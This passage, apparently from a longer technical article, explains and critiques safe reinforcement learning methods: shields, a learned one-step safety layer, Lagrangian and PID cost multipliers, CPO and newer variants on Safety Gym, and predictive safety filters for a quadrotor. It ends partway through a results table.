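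Computing a shield took two seconds or less in the tank, grid-world and driving experiments. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield all learned an optimal policy, but the shielded agents did so much sooner. In a driving task, a simulated car had to circle a block clockwise, and each crash brought a penalty and a restart. The unshielded car was still crashing when training ended. The shielded car, which was not punished when the shield corrected its actions, learned faster and never crashed. The third test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing without any rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The shield ensured that the agent kept both rules but did not change its score or speed of learning.

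The experiment that came closest to testing penalties used a 9-by-9 grid world, where a robot had to visit coloured squares in a fixed order without hitting a wall or standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. One agent had no shield, and another had no shield but received large penalties for unsafe actions. A third ranked three actions at each step and had a shield, with a penalty whenever the shield corrected it. Only the agent with large penalties failed to reach the maximum reward, which fits the expectation that an oversized penalty interferes with learning the task. The experiment is weak evidence for shields in general because the shield came from an exact model of the grid. The ranking also gave the shielded agent extra updates at each step, so blocking unsafe actions explains only part of its faster learning. The published curves show reward per episode instead of a count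 of violations, so they don't show how often the heavily penalised agent broke the rules.

Punishing corrections had its own drawback in a larger grid, where a second robot circled the centre. Only the agent that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no punishment found the best path. Krasowski and colleagues later got the opposite result when they trained agents to stabilise a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. With both replacement and projection, agents penalised for corrections had the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and they outperformed the average unshielded agent. Crediting the executed action improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement.

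The tasks may explain the disagreement. A correction penalty discourages an agent from going where corrections are frequent, which could include squares near a moving robot that lie on the best path. A drone that only has to hover loses little by keeping away from the edge of the safe set. The grid world result doesn't settle the question, and the later experiment covers more algorithms and runs.

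The method's main limitation is scale. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work of building the automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states, which restricts the method to small problems. Somebody also has to write the model by hand. A robot arm or a cooling system has continuous states and actions, and often nobody has an exact model of it.

### A correction learned from data

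Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replaced the hand-written model with one learned from past measurements. They had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where a company already has records of temperatures and control settings. They aimed for no violations at any point in training.

They start from a safety signal, a measured quantity $\bar c(s)$ that must stay at or below a limit $C$. It could be a temperature, for example. Their model predicts only how this signal changes over one step:

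$$\bar c(s') \approx \bar c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a$ is the action, written as a list of numbers. A small neural network takes the current state and outputs $g(s)$, which measures how strongly each part of the action moves the signal. The prediction can depend on the state in complicated ways, but for a given state it changes linearly with the action. To train the network, Dalal and colleagues let an agent take random actions for 1,000 episodes per task and minimised the squared error of the predictions. One hidden layer of ten neurons was enough.

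The straight-line form makes the correction easy to calculate. The safety layer projects the policy's proposed action $\mu$ onto the actions that are safe according to the model:

$$\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar c + g^\top a \le C.$$

If $\mu$ already satisfies the constraint, nothing changes. Otherwise the nearest safe action lies exactly on the limit. The shortest way there runs along $g$, the direction in which the signal changes fastest, so the answer has the form $a^* = \mu - \eta g$ for some number $\eta$. Substituting this into $\bar c + g^\top a^* = C$ gives

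$$\eta = \frac{\bar c + g^\top \mu - C}{g^\top g}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would overshoot the limit. If the action is safe, the fraction is zero or negative and the layer sets $\eta$ to zero.

Suppose a room at 24.6 °C has two heaters and a limit of 25 °C. Over the next step, each unit of power to the first heater adds 0.3 °C, and each unit to the second adds 0.4 °C, so $g = (0.3, 0.4)$. The policy proposes the settings $(1, 0.5)$, which would bring the room to $24.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 25.1$ °C. The overshoot is 0.1 and $g^\top g = 0.25$, so $\eta = 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4$. The layer lowers the settings by $0.4 \times (0.3, 0.4)$ to $(0.88, 0.34)$, which brings the predicted temperature to 25 °C. It turns the second heater down further because that heater warms the room more per unit of power.

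With several constraints, the layer calculates $\eta$ for each and applies only the largest correction. This is correct if at most one constraint is active, meaning that it forces the action to change. Dalal and colleagues accept this restriction because the formula takes three lines of code and almost no time to compute. They had first tried a network that took both state and action as inputs, with a numerical search for a safe action at every step. This approach corrected unsafe actions, but it was slow and numerically unstable, and each constraint needed its own tuned weight.

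### Penalties near the wall

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent set the velocity of a ball to follow a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. The ball moved along a line in one version and inside a cube with sides of length 1 in the other. The agent earned up to 1 point per step for being close to the target. In the other two tasks, the agent controlled the thrust of a spaceship, either in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena, and earned 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target and nothing before that. Leaving the permitted region or touching a wall ended the episode.

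All agents learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. Some had the safety layer, some received a negative reward whenever they came within a margin of the boundary, and some had neither. The negative reward was $-1$ in the ball tasks and $-1{,}000$ in the spaceship tasks. Dalal and colleagues tried six margins from 0.08 to 0.23, with ten random seeds for each. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

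A substantial share of episodes ended in violations at every margin. The best margin differed from task to task and wider margins were not consistently safer, so there was no pattern to help a designer choose one. The comparison with the safety layer used the best margin for each task.

| Task | No protection | Penalty near the boundary | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on a line | Reasonable reward, with violations | More reward, still with violations | Most reward, no violations |
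| Ball in a cube | Reasonable reward only in the better runs | More reward, still with violations | Most reward, no violations |
| Spaceship, both versions | Never learned the task | Strongly negative reward, with violations | Learned quickly, no violations |

The agents with the safety layer had no violations in any of the ten runs on any task. This is strong evidence that for simple physical systems, a rough model of one signal can prevent violations that an agent would otherwise have to learn from. The experiment provides much weaker evidence that penalties don't work, although the table seems to support that conclusion too.

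### Other explanations for the result

Each domain had a single penalty size, and in the spaceship tasks the design may have rewarded crashing. A ship inside the margin receives $-1{,}000$ on every step, and touching the wall ends the episode, so the losses stop. Suppose the ship needs ten steps to get out of the margin but would hit the wall in three. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Dalal and colleagues used, getting out loses about 9,600 points and crashing loses about 3,000, while the target is worth at most 1,000, so an agent that maximises reward should crash. Such situations must have been common, because with the widest margin the penalised strips cover 46% of the corridor's width and the ship starts each episode at a random position.

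The widest margin also conflicts with the task in the cube. The target can appear anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 in each direction, but a margin of 0.23 penalises the ball below 0.23 and above 0.77. The agent therefore loses points for following about 27% of the targets. Both problems depend on where the penalty applies as much as on how large it is. A single large deduction for touching the wall would have avoided them, but Dalal and colleagues did not report testing one.

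Episodes that ended early also slowed learning for the agents without the layer. A spaceship that crashes after two seconds rarely finds the target, so it has little to learn from. Dalal and colleagues attribute the faster learning with the layer to longer exploration, since no episode ended at a wall. The shielded car in Alshiekh and colleagues' driving task had a similar advantage, because the task restarted after every crash. In *Seaquest*, the rules concerned when the submarine should surface, and the shield did not improve learning.

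The layer also had data that the other agents lacked, from 1,000 episodes of random actions run before the comparison began. An episode in this phase ended if it reached the boundary, which was a violation by the standard that Dalal and colleagues later used. They argue that companies already have such data, and that in a real plant a conservative backup controller would take over before any damage. That is reasonable for data centres, but a new robot has no data, so somebody would have to collect it. A fairer comparison would have let the penalised agents learn from the same data.

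The kind of data mattered too. When Dalal and colleagues collected the data by holding one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse. Low prediction error on past data is therefore a poor guide to whether a learned model will make a good shield.

Another weakness is that the layer looks only one step ahead. The robot in the earlier example drives at 2 m/s and needs 2 metres to stop. If it makes ten decisions per second, it moves 0.2 metres per step, so a one-step check finds nothing wrong until the limit is 0.2 metres away. By then, the braking that the formula calculates is far beyond what the robot can do, because the formula doesn't account for the robot's physical limits. Dalal and colleagues recognise that actions can have long-term effects and rely on slack, so the layer began correcting 0.1 from the edge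 in the ball tasks and 0.05 from the walls in the spaceship tasks. The ball needs little slack because the agent sets its velocity directly. The spaceship has momentum, so its clean record is more impressive, but a faster or heavier ship would need a wider gap. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) make the same criticism of one-step layers in *Safety Filtering While Training* and report that Dalal and colleagues' layer did not converge on their drone task.

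The assumption that only one constraint is active fails at corners. Suppose an action would carry the ball 0.2 past one wall of the cube and 0.1 past the adjoining one. If the ball's movements along the two axes are independent and equally sensitive to the action, the layer corrects the larger overshoot but not the smaller one. Dalal and colleagues saw no trouble near corners in their tasks, and they suggest treating the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal where constraints overlap. They also mention checking every combination of active constraints, which is practical when there are few. Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026), in *CALOS*, do this for a quadrotor's three torques, fast enough for thousands of simulations in parallel. Their drone never broke its tilt limits on the trajectory it trained on, and it learned faster than an unconstrained drone. Because that was the comparison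 they made, we can't learn much about penalties from their result.

The straight-line model worked less well for more complicated robots. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, tested the layer alongside other safety methods, all built on the same learning algorithm. They found the model inaccurate for a four-legged robot with eight joint torques, and the layer failed to produce a safe policy in most tasks, although it did well in one called Defense. The layer's record of zero violations therefore comes from the ball and spaceship tasks, where the model was accurate enough.

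Correcting actions can also hide information from the agent. In the room with two heaters, the proposal $(1.3, 0.9)$ would overshoot by 0.35 degrees instead of 0.1, but the layer changes it to the same settings as before, $(0.88, 0.34)$. The two proposals earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell that one was much further from safe than the other. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It does more harm when the correction is part of the policy, as they classify the layer of Dalal and colleagues, than when the agent treats it as part of the environment. The reason is visible in the formula. While the constraint is active and the state stays the same, a small change in the proposal changes the executed action by

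$$\Big(I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g}\Big)\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is zero when $\Delta\mu$ points along $g$. A learning algorithm that follows gradients through the layer therefore receives no signal to move its proposals back towards the safe side. The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, and Markgraf and colleagues found that with suitable remedies, a layer inside the policy can match or beat one outside it.

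Kiemel and Kröger (2021), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, compared penalties with a method that looks further ahead. Their simulated robot arm had to move its seven joints as fast as possible without exceeding limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). At every decision, their method calculates the range of accelerations that leaves at least one permitted option at all later decisions, and maps the policy's output onto that range. In 1,000 test trajectories at 240 decisions per second, the arm never broke a limit, and its average speed was 0.91 on a scale where the best possible policy reaches 0.92. A "hard" penalty, which set the reward to zero on steps with a violation, led to violations in 52.7% of trajectories and an average speed of 0.71. A "soft" penalty, which reduced the reward gradually once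 a joint passed half of its position or velocity limit, lowered violations to 8.0% but also lowered speed to 0.51. At 20 decisions per second, the violation rates were 0% with their method, 41.5% with the hard penalty and 1.2% with the soft penalty. The task suits enforced limits unusually well, because the fastest motion reaches the limits and the soft penalty discourages approaching them. The hard penalty was also mild, because setting the reward to zero takes away no more than the robot would have earned on that step. A joint that briefly exceeds a limit can still earn more reward overall if doing so lets it move faster for the rest of the swing.

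## Penalties that adjust themselves: the Safety Gym benchmarks

The spaceship and robot-arm experiments used only one or two penalties per task, so a different penalty weight might have given a better result. In *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments, trained agents with a range of weights. It used three tasks from SafeLife, a grid world in which patterns of living cells grow, die and spread by simple rules. The agent lost reward for side effects, meaning damage to patterns it didn't need to touch.

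In the pattern-creation task, the agent had to fill marked squares with living cells, and green patterns stood in the way. The combined score was

$$75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\Big(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\Big) - 200\,(\text{side effects}),$$

where length is the number of steps in the episode. An agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps scores 0. Every trained agent scored less than that. Some earned a moderately high reward and others caused few side effects, but no weight produced both.

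Removing patterns was easier, and most agents scored well. Below a weight of about 0.35, the exact value made little difference. Above it, performance collapsed, and side effects fell to almost nothing only because the agents had stopped doing the task. The two-route robot also switches abruptly when the penalty passes the shadow price, but its new route still reaches the goal.

In the navigation task, the agent could reach the exit through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that recover from damage. Larger penalties reduced the side effects somewhat, but the agents did not reliably learn to prefer the yellow region at any penalty weight. An automatic search for the right weight is unlikely to fix this, since the agents had not learned which patterns were fragile. Such a search can help when a suitable weight exists and the designer doesn't know it.

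### From a cost limit to a multiplier

The Lagrangian method searches for the weight during training. It combines the reward $J(\pi)$, the cost $J_c(\pi)$ and the limit $d$ of a CMDP in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then chooses $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent picks an enormous $\lambda$ and drives $L$ towards minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the reward $J(\pi)$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the limit:

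$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda) = \max_{\pi:\, J_c(\pi) \le d} J(\pi).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is constant, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a penalised reward. In a CMDP, choosing $\lambda$ before the policy doesn't change the final value, under the standard conditions that the agent may randomise and that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. The solution is a saddle point, where no other policy raises $L$ and no other multiplier lowers it.

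Training approaches this point from both sides. The agent adjusts its policy to increase $L$, using the gradient $\nabla J - \lambda \nabla J_c$. The multiplier moves the other way. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so a step downhill with step size $\eta$ gives

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Belouadah and colleagues start the multiplier at 0.001 and use a step size of 0.035 with a cost limit of 25. Suppose the average cost per episode is 60 in the first batch of training data, 45 in the second and 20 in the third.

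| Batch | Average cost | Excess over 25 | Change in $\lambda$ | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 35 | +1.225 | 1.226 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | +0.700 | 1.926 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | −0.175 | 1.751 |

At the starting value, an episode with 60 violations loses only 0.06 points, so the agent begins training with almost no reason to avoid them. After one update, the same episode would lose about 74 points, though software often smooths or rescales these steps, which can make the change more gradual. The calculation takes almost no time and needs only a count of violations.

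Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and co-authors published in 2017, calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It approximates reward and cost by straight lines around the current policy and looks for the change $x$ in the policy's parameters that solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + a^\top x \le 0, \quad x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

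Here $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $c$ is the current excess over the limit, and $H$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the agent's choices. The last condition keeps the step small enough for the approximations to hold. If no such step brings the predicted cost within the limit, CPO ignores the reward for that update and reduces the cost as fast as it can. In theory, this keeps the cost of every policy during training close to the limit, but only if the estimates of $g$, $a$ and $c$ are accurate.

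### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared CPO with Lagrangian penalties on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks they built at OpenAI. A robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. The robot is either a simple vehicle called Point, a two-wheeled Car, or Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joint controls. The floor contains danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and buttons that the robot shouldn't press. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a safe route. The three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles combine to make 18 environments.

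The cost is 1 on every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25 per episode, so an agent could be unsafe on 2.5% of steps and still satisfy the constraint. Training took 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. Even an agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout training would accumulate 250,000 unsafe steps as Point or Car and 2.5 million as Doggo.

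Ray and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO both without cost information and with a Lagrangian penalty, and they also trained CPO. They didn't train an agent with a fixed penalty, so their results can't show whether an adjustable weight works better than a well-chosen fixed one. Instead, they argued against fixed weights on the grounds that a designer can't calculate the right weight in advance and that a safe optimal policy doesn't make training safe.

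The results below are averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that PPO without a constraint scores 1 in every column.

| Agent | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

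The Lagrangian agents removed nearly all the excess cost but lost at least two thirds of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to remove the rest to approximation errors, and note that the result contradicts the earlier finding that CPO enforced constraints better than Lagrangian methods.

The averages hide large differences between robots. With Point, the TRPO agent with a Lagrangian penalty earned 57% as much reward as unconstrained PPO. With Doggo, it earned 5% as much, and the PPO agent with a Lagrangian penalty earned none. Both Doggo agents approximately satisfied the limit, but so would a robot that stayed still. Unconstrained agents had learned to walk with Doggo, so the constraint, not just the robot's body, kept the constrained agents from learning the task.

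The last column of the table counts violations throughout training, and the Lagrangian agents reduced them to about a quarter of PPO's level. Many later comparisons left this measure out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that safety benchmarks have mostly compared the reward and cost of the final policy.

For their 2019 figures, Ray and colleagues used three random seeds per environment, and they warned that their hand-tuned settings didn't show the best each algorithm could do. Researchers now mostly use Safety-Gymnasium, a successor that Ji and colleagues released in 2023. It adds tasks in which a simulated animal or humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit. In recent tests, CPO comes much closer to the limit on violations than it did in 2019.

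### Why the multiplier overshoots

If the designer tolerates a touch on 5% of trips, the two-route robot should take the short route half the time, and the multiplier should settle at 20, the shadow price. A simple model shows why it doesn't. Let $q$ be the share of trips on the short route, and suppose that both quantities change smoothly at rates set by two constants, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = A\,(2 - 0.1\lambda), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = B\,(0.1q - 0.05).$$

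While $\lambda$ is below 20, the short route pays better and the robot takes it more and more often. When $\lambda$ finally reaches 20, $q$ is therefore at its highest and the robot is touching walls far too often. The multiplier keeps rising until $q$ has fallen back to one half. By then it is well above 20, so the robot goes on shifting to the long route and becomes too cautious. The multiplier then falls, and the cycle repeats. Differentiating the second equation and substituting the first gives

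$$\frac{d^2\lambda}{dt^2} = -0.01\,AB\,(\lambda - 20),$$

which is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. If $q$ starts at one half and $\lambda$ at zero, and $q$ never reaches 0 or 1, the multiplier swings between 0 and 40 for ever. Averaged over time, the robot takes the short route on half its trips and meets the limit exactly. At most moments, though, its policy is either too risky or too timid, and the designer who stops training gets whichever policy the robot has at that point.

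Real training isn't this regular, but the delay has the same cause. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, so it is still small when violations begin and stays large after they stop. Updating the multiplier in smaller steps doesn't remove the delay, because it also prolongs the initial period when the penalty for violations is small.

Control engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update is integral control, which responds to accumulated error. They add the other two parts of a PID controller (proportional, integral and derivative). Writing $e_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ for the excess in batch $k$, a standard controller of this kind sets

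$$\lambda_k = \max\Big(0,\; K_I \sum_{i \le k} e_i + K_P\, e_k + K_D\,(e_k - e_{k-1})\Big).$$

The proportional term responds to the current excess, so the penalty increases as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and decreases as soon as the cost drops. In the two-route model, it damps the swings by adding to the penalty exactly when $q$ is above one half. The derivative term responds to the direction of change. If the average cost climbs from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, the ordinary update lowers the multiplier because the agent is still within the limit, but the derivative term raises it because the cost is rising toward the limit.

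OmniSafe is a software library that implements many safe reinforcement learning methods. Its *Case Study* plots the cost of individual episodes throughout training, over 10 million steps and five random seeds per task. PPO with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty earned high rewards, but its costs swung widely. Using PID control to adjust the penalty markedly reduced the most extreme violations.

PID control has its own settings, however, and poor choices can greatly reduce reward. In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, the PID agent had an average cost of 25.1 on a navigation task called PointGoal, almost exactly the limit, but earned a reward of only 6.4, compared with 21.8 for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. On the running task Ant, it earned slightly more than the ordinary version. The difference suggests that the controller's settings suited running better than navigation.

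### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Belouadah and colleagues propose a correction that acts at once when the cost exceeds the limit. Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), keeps the ordinary multiplier and adds a temporary amount to it:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, J_c - d)}{\lVert \nabla J_c \rVert^2}.$$

The fraction comes from finding the smallest change in the policy's parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit. The calculation is the same as in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, except that it corrects the policy's parameters instead of a single action. The gradient $\nabla J_c$ measures how sensitive the cost is to those parameters. Suppose the cost exceeds the limit by 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the gradient has length 2, the method adds 0.75 to the multiplier. If it has length 5, a small change in the policy has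 a large effect on the cost, so the method adds only 0.12. The method computes one extra gradient per batch of training data.

The results below use a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds per task. Each cell gives the final reward, then the final average cost.

| Task | PPO with Lagrangian penalty | PPO with PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
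| PointButton | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| CarButton | 0.5 / 25.8 | −1.4 / 32.7 | 0.9 / 33.3 | 0.7 / 23.4 |
| Ant | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,232 / 24.5 |

CSPO was within the limit on all five tasks, but the ordinary Lagrangian penalty did nearly as well on most of them. The two methods differed more clearly in how long violations lasted. On PointGoal, once the average cost had risen above the limit, CSPO took 3.1 epochs to bring it back and the ordinary penalty took 7.1. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so these are about 62,000 and 142,000 steps. On Ant, CSPO took 5.2 epochs and the ordinary penalty took 14.0.

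Belouadah and colleagues also counted violations during training, apparently as the number of epochs, out of 500 per run, in which the average cost was above the limit. On PointGoal, the count was 66 for CSPO, 112 for the ordinary penalty and 144 for PID. But on PointButton the ordinary penalty had fewer violations than CSPO (83 against 104), and on Ant both had about 122, so faster recovery did not always mean fewer violations. The comparison may favour CSPO a little, because its designers chose one value of $\alpha$ for navigation and another for running, while their table of settings lists a single configuration for each competing method.

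The Lagrangian method only partly relieves the designer of choosing a penalty. When Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value, PPO with an ordinary penalty often became overly cautious if the value was large and could keep violating the constraint for a long time if it was small. The step size mattered too. CSPO was less sensitive to both choices, though a starting value of 0.1 still made it too cautious early in training.

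Another way to avoid the delay is to penalise the agent before it reaches the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier, a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit from the safe side. In place of a multiplier, it has the weight

$$\frac{1}{\tau\,(d - J_c)},$$

up to a maximum of $\tau$. With $\tau = 10$, a policy whose cost is 1 below the limit has a weight of 0.1. At 0.1 below the limit, the weight is 1. At 0.01 below, it reaches 10 and stays there, even if the cost goes on to exceed the limit. Yang and colleagues also add a bonus that directs exploration when the policy is close to the limit.

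The weight responds immediately because it depends only on the current cost. But the designer sets its maximum in advance, so that maximum has to exceed the shadow price, like any other fixed penalty. The shadow price for the two-route robot is 20, so with the barrier alone and $\tau = 10$, the robot would always take the short route. With $\tau = 100$, the best policy takes the short route on 49.5% of trips, just inside the limit.

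In the tests, robots had to run fast while keeping the cost of speeding below a limit. The table gives average costs over six random seeds, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Robot | Cost limit | Preemptive penalty | TRPO with Lagrangian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239 ± 3 | 259 ± 40 |
| Walker | 333 | 313 ± 18 | 295 ± 61 |
| Ant | 465 | 449 ± 8 | 467 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 432 ± 16 | 515 ± 294 |

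The preemptive penalty kept the average cost within the limit for all four robots and earned more reward than the Lagrangian penalty. Its narrow intervals are more impressive. With HalfCheetah, the Lagrangian interval runs from about 220 to about 810, so a designer could hardly predict the result of a single training run.

Yang and colleagues also state that their method accumulates fewer violations during training than Lagrangian methods, from any starting policy and by a margin that grows without bound. This can't be true in general, because if the limit is so high that no policy exceeds it, both methods have zero violations. The learning curves support a narrower claim for these tasks, since costs oscillated less under their method, but the paper's main results don't include total violations during training.

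*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) makes the transition smoother still. The agent earns a small bonus for staying within the cost limit, and the bonus gradually turns into a penalty as the cost rises. The bonus levels off well inside the limit so the agent doesn't neglect its task to collect it. One setting controls how large the bonus can become. Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that when this setting was low, the agent earned much higher rewards in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks but frequently violated the constraint. Their proof that the method finds the right policy also requires a penalty factor at least as large as the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

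### Budgets and bans

An agent succeeds on these benchmarks if its average cost is at or just below a positive limit. The CSPO agent on PointGoal counts as safe with a cost of 23.7, although it violates the constraint on about 24 of every 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues set each cost limit at half the cost of an agent trained without any constraint, so robots that count as safe still break the speed limit about half as often as robots that ignore it. The ordinary Lagrangian update also pushes the agent up towards the limit, because the multiplier shrinks when the cost is below it, and the agent can then earn more reward by accepting more violations.

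As with any penalty, the agent learns from its violations. Ray and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of standard methods that have neither a model of the environment nor a memory of earlier experience. A better rule for adjusting the multiplier can shorten the periods when violations exceed the limit, but it can respond only after the first violations.

These methods have the advantage of needing only a sensor for violations, whereas a shield for Safety Gym would have to predict the paths of moving obstacles and how Doggo's twelve joint controls move its body. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer used a learned model that was already too inaccurate for a simpler four-legged robot. This is a good argument for using penalties on complicated machines, although the Lagrangian agents of 2019 earned almost no reward with Doggo.

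Many real requirements also allow some violations. A motor can run hot for some minutes a day without wearing out early, and a delivery robot can brush against a hedge now and then. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which fewer violations no longer make the system meaningfully safer. A cost limit expresses this directly. OpenAI's announcement post, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate, so the designer doesn't have to guess the fine.

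The example works for scratched bumpers, but the acceptable rate of injured pedestrians during training is zero. With $d = 0$, the ordinary update becomes $\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta J_c(\pi_k)$. The cost can't be negative, so the multiplier rises after every batch with a violation and never falls. But the penalty grows only after accidents, and the Lagrangian agent that Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained with this limit kept colliding.

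## Drones trained with penalties and with safety filters

Engineers know the physics of small drones well enough to predict many crashes. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used this knowledge to build a shield for the Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, and compared it with fixed penalties. Their 2024 experiments predate several of the Lagrangian methods above, but they measured violations, training time and task performance together, and they flew a real drone.

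### Predict, check, correct

Their shield is a model predictive safety filter, a design described in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). At each step the policy proposes an action $\mu$, and the filter then works in three stages.

1. *Predict.* Starting from the current state, a model of the drone gives the states that a sequence of $H$ actions would lead to. The model is never exact, so the filter calculates a set $X_i$ of possible states for each future step $i$.
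2. *Check.* Every set must lie inside the permitted region $X_c$. The last one must also lie inside a terminal set $X_{\text{term}}$, in which a simple controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely.
3. *Correct.* Among the sequences that pass, the filter picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal.

As a formula, the filter solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \lVert u_0 - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad X_i \subseteq X_c \text{ for } i < H, \quad X_H \subseteq X_{\text{term}}.$$

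The drone executes only $u_0$, and the filter solves the problem again at the next step.

Suppose the wheeled robot is driving at 2 m/s down its narrow corridor, 2.3 metres from the end wall. It chooses an action ten times per second and can brake at 1 m/s². Its terminal set consists of states in which it is standing still without touching the wall. The policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². One step later, the robot would be 2.095 metres from the wall and would need 2.205 metres to stop, so no sequence that begins with this action passes the check. The filter instead applies the largest acceleration that passes, about 0.48 m/s². The earlier one-step safety layer would have allowed the original action, because the robot wouldn't touch anything on the next step.

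The horizon $H$ has to be long enough for the robot to stop. With a horizon of 10 steps, or one second, the filter could never let it drive faster than 1 m/s. Uncertainty adds to the distance the robot must keep. If each prediction can be wrong by 1 centimetre and the errors add up, the robot may end a two-second stop 20 centimetres closer to the wall than the model predicts. The filter would then make it brake at once when it is 2.3 metres from the wall.

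The guarantee extends beyond the horizon because the filter can reuse its old plan. After the robot executes the first action, the filter can keep the rest of the plan and add one action from the terminal controller at the end. If the filter finds a safe plan at the first step, it can therefore find one at every later step, as long as the model's errors stay within the assumed bound.

### A path that leaves the permitted region

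In the simulator safe-control-gym, the drone had to fly a figure-eight in 5 seconds, or 250 steps. Each step earned $\exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres to the moving target point, so a perfect flight would earn 250. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave the region at the outer bends. The task also limited speed, tilt and rotation. The position limit conflicted only mildly with the reward, because staying inside the region required missing the target by roughly 10 centimetres at most, which reduces a step's reward by 2%.

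All the agents learned with PPO, using five random seeds for each setting. The penalised agents trained without a filter and lost $\beta$ points on every step with a violation. The filtered agents trained with a filter that planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. Unlike the penalised agents, they also had a correction penalty in their reward, $\alpha \lVert \mu - u_0 \rVert^2$, which grows with the size of the correction, and they began episodes only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan.

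| Training | Return with filter on | Steps with a violation in training | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 200.2 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
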